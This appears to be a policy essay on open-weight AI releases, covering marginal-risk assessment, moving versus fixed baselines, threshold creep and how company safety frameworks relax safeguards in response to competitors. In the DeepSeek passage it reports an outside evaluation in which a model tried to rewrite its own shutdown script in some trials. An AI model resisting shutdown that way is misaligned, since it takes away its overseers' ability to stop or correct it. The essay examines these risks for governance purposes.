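Another argument for open models is that they keep control of the technology from concentrating in a few hands. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, told MIT Technology Review that this is the clearest case for them, according to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). This benefit would be valuable even if open models saved nobody any money. It is also the hardest argument to reconcile with restricting the strongest models, since those would give their owners the most power.

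### What governments have done

Governments have tested open models more than they have restricted them. The House report warns at length about Chinese models, but its first recommendations are to build a competitive American alternative. The committees worry mainly that American companies will come to depend on technology whose developers answer to the Chinese government. An American model with equally dangerous weights would solve that problem, but it would not make anyone safer from hackers.

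China might restrict releases first, also for its own reasons. According to the House report, Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, and new licenses for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A country that has used free models to win customers may eventually want to charge them or keep its best technology at home. Either move would reduce the supply of open weights without establishing a norm against publishing dangerous ones.

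### Did anyone say where they would stop?

Developers eventually released every model described here that they had delayed on safety grounds. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for nine months and gpt-oss for a few weeks, and Zhipu held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Neither company announced beforehand what result would make it cancel any of these releases. A delay without such a limit can still be useful if the company uses the time well, but outsiders cannot tell whether the model passed its tests or the company lost patience.

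Meta did set a limit in advance, in a framework published in February 2025 under which it would not release a model it judged high-risk. Two months later it released its Llama 4 models, and Özcan and colleagues observed that it had published no assessment of them against the framework. Meta may well have tested the models and found them safe, but nobody outside the company could check whether it had applied the limit or kept to it.

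On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek announced that it will not publish the weights of a model that matches the leading closed models in any of four areas (cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation, and loss of human control) unless an internal analysis shows a safe margin below its red lines. It will test every candidate for open release without the safeguards that protect its online service. In an outside evaluation the week before the announcement, one of its models tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 percent of trials with those safeguards and 40 percent without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

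This goes further than anything DeepSeek did for R1 and is the clearest advance commitment by any leading Chinese open developer described here. However, DeepSeek will rely on expert judgment rather than fixed numbers, and its ethics committee, which must approve the riskier releases, consists mostly of its own staff. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. In early December the policy was only days old, and DeepSeek had not yet had to choose between following it and publishing its best model.

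## Judging each release against models already available

OpenAI and Moonshot both defended open releases partly by comparing them with other open models. Even if every such claim about marginal risk is true, the total danger can keep rising, because each release can become part of the baseline for the next.

### What one release adds

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed a method for assessing the marginal risk of open models. They were responding to studies that reported alarming things a model could do but didn't compare them with what people could do without the model. For example, an open model might give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but so might an internet search.

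Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An assessor starts with a specific threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk that would exist without open models and the defenses already in place. Next, the assessor looks for evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The researchers checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete.

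The method can also count against openness. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let almost anyone depict a particular person and users could easily get around the developer's safeguards.

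Their finding on software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically as models improved. That assumption looks weaker after the open releases and cyberattacks of autumn 2026, so a finding of low marginal risk can go out of date quickly.

Marginal risk is still worth assessing when deciding on a single release. If a new model offers criminals nothing they don't already have, withholding it protects nobody and deprives other people of its benefits. But Kapoor and colleagues warned that their method could not settle release decisions alone, because it does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The method also has no step for adding up the risk from successive releases.

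### Fixed and moving baselines

How much risk a release appears to add depends heavily on the baseline. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, compare two kinds. A "pre-AI" baseline is a fixed point without modern AI systems, such as a world with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it moves whenever somebody releases a more dangerous one. Alaga and Chen found that developers did not consistently specify which kind they used.

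An invented example illustrates the difference. Suppose testers could score how dangerous an open model is, starting from zero. Under a relative rule, a new model may score up to 5 points more than the most dangerous open model already available. Under a fixed rule, no open model may score above 20. Each developer uses the full allowance:

| Release | Danger score | Points added | Relative rule | Fixed limit of 20 |
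|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | passes | passes |
| Fourth | 20 | 5 | passes | passes |
| Fifth | 25 | 5 | passes | fails |
| Tenth | 50 | 5 | passes | fails |

If a rule allows each release to be somewhat more dangerous than the models already available, every developer can follow it and the tenth model can still be ten times as dangerous as the first. Thomas Schelling described a similar progression in a child who is told to stay out of the water, but who dips his feet in, then wades, and gradually goes deeper.

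The relative rule limits the size of each step but not the number of steps or how quickly they come. It is also easy to get around. A developer with a model 10 points above the baseline could first release a weaker version 5 points above it, which would raise the baseline enough for the stronger model to comply.

Mistakes tend to push the baseline up. Suppose the most dangerous open model actually scores 20, but a developer thinks it scores 23 and releases a model that scores 28. The next developer's baseline is then 28. Another developer may err in the other direction and release a milder model, but that doesn't lower the baseline, because the more dangerous model is still available.

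The example leaves out defenses. If software makers and other defenders improved enough between releases to offset 5 points each time, the tenth model would do no more harm than the first, and a fixed limit of 20 would forbid models that were no longer especially dangerous. Much of the disagreement about moving baselines is therefore about whether defenses keep pace. They may keep pace with hacking, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, but vaccines and disease surveillance take much longer to improve than software.

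DeepSeek's December 2026 policy also has a moving threshold. It requires extra safety analysis only for models that match the leading closed models in a dangerous area. As closed models improve, the threshold rises, so a model that would need the analysis now might not need it a year later.

### What companies' frameworks allow

Many AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In October 2025, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues examined the frameworks of thirteen organizations for *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). At least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

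Most of these clauses concern safeguards on models that a company keeps closed, but open releases can affect those safeguards. Microsoft, for example, compares a new model with tools that include "currently available open-weights models". A dangerous open release could therefore justify weaker safeguards on closed models too.

OpenAI added a section titled "Marginal risk" to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It says OpenAI could adjust its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk."

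OpenAI was still using the framework in 2026. In May it called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), and the rewrite could change the clause on competitors. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking and said it required stronger safeguards.

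Anthropic has changed its position more. In 2023 it said it might loosen its restrictions, but only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. It broadened this exception in October 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still promised safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels." But Anthropic could lower those safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small."

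Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old version started from strong future safeguards and allowed weaker ones if competitors lagged behind. The new version starts from weaker safeguards and adds more if competitors do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic now presents some of its earlier commitments as recommendations for the whole industry.

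Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, sets conditions on arguments from marginal risk. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

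This history looks like creep, because a narrow exception in 2023 became a broader one in 2024, and by 2026 the policy started from weaker commitments. There is some evidence that the earlier exceptions made the last change easier to accept. Williams and Freund were less worried than others when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, partly because the old policy had always contained an escape clause. But they also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the company cited competition, not its earlier exceptions, as its reason for the change. Anthropic kept the protections already in place, and in July it wrote that the situation it was preparing for, in which it paused while less careful developers went ahead, had "not yet arisen."

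In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said that it might adjust its security for a model if the model was no more capable than "other publicly available models that have weaker security," or if it judged that the benefits of publishing the weights outweighed the risks. It made the framework slightly stricter by removing a broader sentence from the February version, under which its adoption of the protocols depended on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

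Meta's February 2025 framework treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model." This test gives a strange result when two companies have models that would each be enough for an attacker. Neither model counts as critical, because the attacker could use the other, even though withholding both would prevent the attack. Williams and colleagues compare the problem to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each owner can say that its mine made no difference, but some courts would hold all five liable.

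Williams and colleagues thought the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seemed to let companies compare their models with open models when making decisions about security. They found it less clear whether companies could use such comparisons to justify weakening other safeguards.

### When copying a competitor adds risk

OpenAI and Anthropic justified their clauses by arguing that weakening the safeguards on their own models might add little to total risk if a competitor's equally capable model lacked them. According to Williams and colleagues, a company relying on this argument would need to know how capable the other model was, how well its safeguards worked and what effect its own change would have. Companies often struggle to answer the first two questions about their own models, and they have commercial reasons to prefer answers that justify weaker safeguards.

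For deliberate misuse, the total risk stays the same only under certain conditions:

- Attackers know about the competitor's dangerous model. They may instead use a better-known one, and become more likely to succeed once its safeguards are weaker.
- They can switch to the other model easily. Running an open model may take equipment and skill that some of them lack.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues thought this condition unlikely to hold, because different models have different strengths.

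Accidents are harder to excuse by pointing to a competitor's model. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault harms additional people. Williams and colleagues suggest that if one model carried a 1 percent chance of a loss-of-control disaster, a second such model might double the risk. That is roughly right if the risks are independent, but less so if both models would fail for the same reason.

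Safety standards could erode over time even if each judgment is accurate. Williams and colleagues describe a sudden "race to the bottom," in which one careless developer lowers its safeguards and the others follow to keep up. The slower "boiling frog" effect they describe is threshold creep, in which many companies each accept a small increase in risk and nobody notices the total.

The industry has raised the same concern. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) warned that a moving baseline could allow "risk creep," as small increases from several models compound, and that irresponsible developers could shift the baseline for everyone. The forum's members at the time were the same six companies that Williams and colleagues later identified.

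### The case for a moving baseline

The Frontier Model Forum also saw problems with a fixed baseline. A standard set in 2023 and never adjusted could put developers who kept to it at a disadvantage while others went ahead with weaker safeguards. Anthropic argues that the least careful developers would then set the pace, and that more responsible developers would be unable to do safety research. With open models, a company that withheld its weights might lose users to a competitor that published an equally dangerous model.

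The availability of other models is a good argument for a release when a competitor's model is equivalent. It is much weaker when the new model is somewhat more capable, because attackers don't yet have the extra capability. The advantage to a careful company is also uncertain, since a company that keeps matching its less careful competitors gradually becomes less careful itself.

Moonshot's approach suggests a stricter test, in which a new model may match the available ones but not exceed them. In the example above, an allowance of zero would have kept the score where it started. European transport regulation has a similar principle, that a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

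The stricter test keeps the level of danger steady only if every developer applies it. But a developer that applies it while others release more dangerous models follows the increase in danger without causing it.

OpenAI can reply that its clause has protections against a race to the bottom. The company must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and judge that weaker safeguards would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm." It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share information showing that they are. The announcement is especially valuable because a public record would let others count how many times OpenAI has weakened its safeguards.

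The requirement to stay more protective than a competitor is less useful when the competitor's model is open, because people can remove that model's safeguards and almost any filter on a closed model would be more protective. Two companies that both followed OpenAI's rule could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, but a third company with no such rule could lead both to lower theirs almost to its level.

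### Possible remedies

Developers could measure every model against the world as it was on a fixed date. Anthropic does something like this in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The policy's example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But the policy also lets Anthropic consider marginal risk when deciding whether to go ahead, so a company can measure risk from a fixed date without committing to stop at any particular level.

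The measurement will probably get harder, because testers need a comparison group that works without newer AI, and people who have used newer AI for years may no longer work as they did in 2023. Even a rough figure would be better than none. In the example, the developer of the fifth model would have to report both that it added 5 points and that it was 25 points above the starting point. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers at least state which baseline they used.

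An absolute limit would set a stopping point. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider limits of this kind more principled than limits on what a model can do. But a limit on an increase needs a baseline, and unless the rule ties that baseline to a date, each new developer could add the full permitted increase again.

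Such risks are also difficult to estimate, because catastrophes are too rare to provide much evidence. A limit on capabilities is easier to test but can be hard to define. Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that automates research twice in the five months after its February rewrite, and acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize." The revisions may have been improvements, but a limit does little to constrain a company that can change it alone.

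A strict limit may also discourage a company from admitting that its model has reached the limit. Williams and Freund report this as one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy. Under the old version, declaring that a model had passed the next threshold could have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Outside testers would have less reason to ignore evidence that a model had passed a threshold.

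Schelling's objection to limits on the size of nuclear weapons applies here. On a continuous scale of danger, 20 is no more natural a limit than 25. A limit described in words might stand out more, such as "a model that lets someone with an undergraduate science degree make a catastrophic biological weapon." People would still argue over whether a particular model had reached that limit, but they would at least have the same limit in mind.

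Tiered release takes account of how much control the developer keeps. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta assesses risk for the type of release it plans, whether closed, limited or open-weight. The same model could therefore be acceptable as an online service but not as a download. Unlike the earlier stages, publishing the weights cannot be undone, so it is a natural place to require stronger evidence. But if the developer states no reason for keeping a model at an earlier stage, tiers only postpone the release of its weights. Kapoor and colleagues caution that closed models are not automatically safe, since their safeguards can fail too.

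The last remedy is for someone outside the companies to track the total risk. Williams and colleagues think the "boiling frog" effect is especially plausible if nobody does. British and American government testers already evaluate individual models, but anyone tracking total risk would also have to follow how people combine models, what harm results and whether defenses are improving.

The information for this is poor. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes data on how people use AI as limited and often pieced together from voluntary reports. Reporting to the public databases of AI incidents is also voluntary. Some external assessors are not fully independent, because the developer chooses and pays them and may be able to block publication of bad results. For open models, a tracker would have to rely more on reports from victims and defenders.

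To avoid the NTIA's problem of finding the evidence only after a release, a tracker would have to estimate how much risk the next few releases were likely to add and warn governments before the total became unacceptable. Alaga and Chen urge developers to prepare to reduce the combined risk by then. With open models, that would mostly mean strengthening defenses.
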